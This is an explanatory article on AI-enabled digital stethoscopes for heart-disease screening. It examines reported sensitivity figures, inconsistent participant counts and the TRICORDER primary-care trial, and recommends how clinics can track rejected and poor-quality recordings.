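*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) compared software with primary care doctors in 357 people aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. The doctors used ordinary stethoscopes, while study coordinators made the digital recordings. The software had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 86.9%, compared with 46.2% and 95.6% for the doctors. These sensitivities are consistent with the software finding 12 of 13 cases and the doctors finding 6. Among the other 344 people, the software would have wrongly flagged about 45 and the doctors about 15.

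The abstract doesn't state how many recordings failed or how the researchers counted those patients. Accounts of what appears to be the same study also give different numbers of participants. Eko Health's *AI enabled digital stethoscope for detecting VHD in primary care* gives 369 enrolled, and a preprint, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, gives 368. None of the summaries explains the drop to 357. The missing 12 people may have had poor recordings, no echocardiogram or some other problem.

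There are so few cases that if one of the 12 lost patients had valve disease and counted as missed, the software's sensitivity would be 86%, and with two it would be 80%. The preprint's figures, 94.1% for the software and 41.2% for the doctors, match 16 and 7 cases out of 17, so the journal version has four fewer cases. A narrower definition may explain the difference, since the preprint's title refers to "clinically significant" disease and the journal's to "moderate-to-severe" disease.

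The study's definition of a case could also hide the effect of noise. The reference standard combined echocardiography with listeners' judgements of whether a murmur was audible in the recordings. The preprint describes the target as "audible" valve disease, which suggests that a case needed both valve disease on the echocardiogram and an audible murmur. If so, when noise covered a murmur, the listeners would miss it too, and the patient would not be counted as a case the software should have found. A fairer count would include everyone with valve disease on the echocardiogram.

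### TRICORDER

TRICORDER, a British trial, tested Eko's stethoscope in ordinary general practice by randomly assigning practices to receive the device or continue with usual care. Its protocol is *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians decided when to use the device. They had one training session, which included troubleshooting poor signals, and a printed guide beside each device.

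Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial College London's account of the results, that the trial involved 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients, and that clinicians performed nearly 13,000 examinations in 12 months. The account does not give the number of failed recordings. Overall, practices with the device did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than the others. Patients examined with it had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as those not examined, but clinicians may have chosen people who already seemed ill.

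The main comparison accounts for failed recordings even though it doesn't count them. Researchers took diagnoses from medical records and compared whole practices, so people whose recordings failed stayed in the total. If nobody found such a person's disease in some other way, the missed case counted against the device. Studies that analyse only accepted recordings leave out these cases.

The trial can't show how much failed recordings contributed to the disappointing result, though. Its researchers blame low use, which they attribute to extra steps and poor links with electronic records. Repeating a failed recording also adds a step. About half the practices used the device, so 13,000 examinations a year is roughly ten or eleven a month for each of them. If a fifth failed, each would see only about two failures a month, too few to notice a pattern.

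Under the protocol, practices were to receive regular reports on the number of positive results and the share of those patients referred or treated, but not on failed recordings. However, the researchers planned to link the device's usage data and results to patient records in North West London, so they may be able to count failures there.

The recording position also limits screening for valve disease. Clinicians were to record for 15 seconds at the pulmonary position, which made the least difference when it was left out in McDonald and colleagues' test. A clean recording there is therefore weak evidence that the aortic and mitral valves are healthy.

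### What a clinic should track

The performance of medical AI can drift as patients and care change, and Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, call for continuous monitoring and recalibration. For heart sounds, a new phone model, a worn diaphragm or a new staff member could cause similar drift. The rejection rate is an early warning that is easy to track because it doesn't require an echocardiogram.

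| What to count | How to break it down | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings rejected | User, device and site | Poor technique, a faulty sensor or a noisy room |
| Share of people rejected | Age, body mass index, heart rhythm, lung disease | Groups that the check or device serves badly |
| Attempts per person | User and patient group | Whether repeats work, and when to stop |
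| People left without a result | Site, patient group and what happened next | Who still needs an examination |
| Accepted recordings that listeners find unusable | Device and site | Noise that the check misses |

Some people can need help with recording even when few recordings are poor overall. *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation* reports on a programme in which 13,741 participants made more than 1.1 million home ECG recordings, and software marked only 3.7% as poor. The programme also tracked each participant, and anyone with at least 25% poor recordings at any time between days 4 and 10 qualified for a training call. A heart-sound programme could do the same for patients who record themselves at home.

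Clinics need to allow for chance before blaming a user for rejected recordings. If the overall rejection rate is 15%, a nurse who makes 40 recordings would typically have six rejected, and as many as ten would not be unusual. Patients also affect the rate, so someone who works in a lung clinic may have more rejections than a less careful colleague elsewhere. A fair comparison uses similar patients, or the same user on different devices.

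Tracking quality across attempts shows when a recording is worth repeating. In *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, the share of poor ECGs fell from 18.6% after the first attempt to 7.8% after the second and 4.7% after the third. Noise or a drifting baseline explained 17 of the 24 poor first recordings, and both can change between attempts. If a clinic notes why each recording was rejected, it can repeat those rejected for noise and move sooner to another device or a referral for the rest.

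Checking accepted recordings by ear takes more effort because few of them are bad. If 30% of all recordings are unusable and a check has the error rates that Tang's team reported, about 2% of the accepted recordings would be bad. If a listener finds no bad recordings in a random sample of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If there are none in 150, the limit falls to 2%. Two people should listen separately, because experts often disagree about quality, and they should judge whether a faint murmur would be audible.

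They should also listen to some rejected recordings, since only those can include clean murmurs that the check wrongly rejected. If the programme sends people with rejected recordings for echocardiography, it can compare their rate of valve disease with the rate among everyone else. If their rate is higher, dropping them from the programme would be especially harmful.
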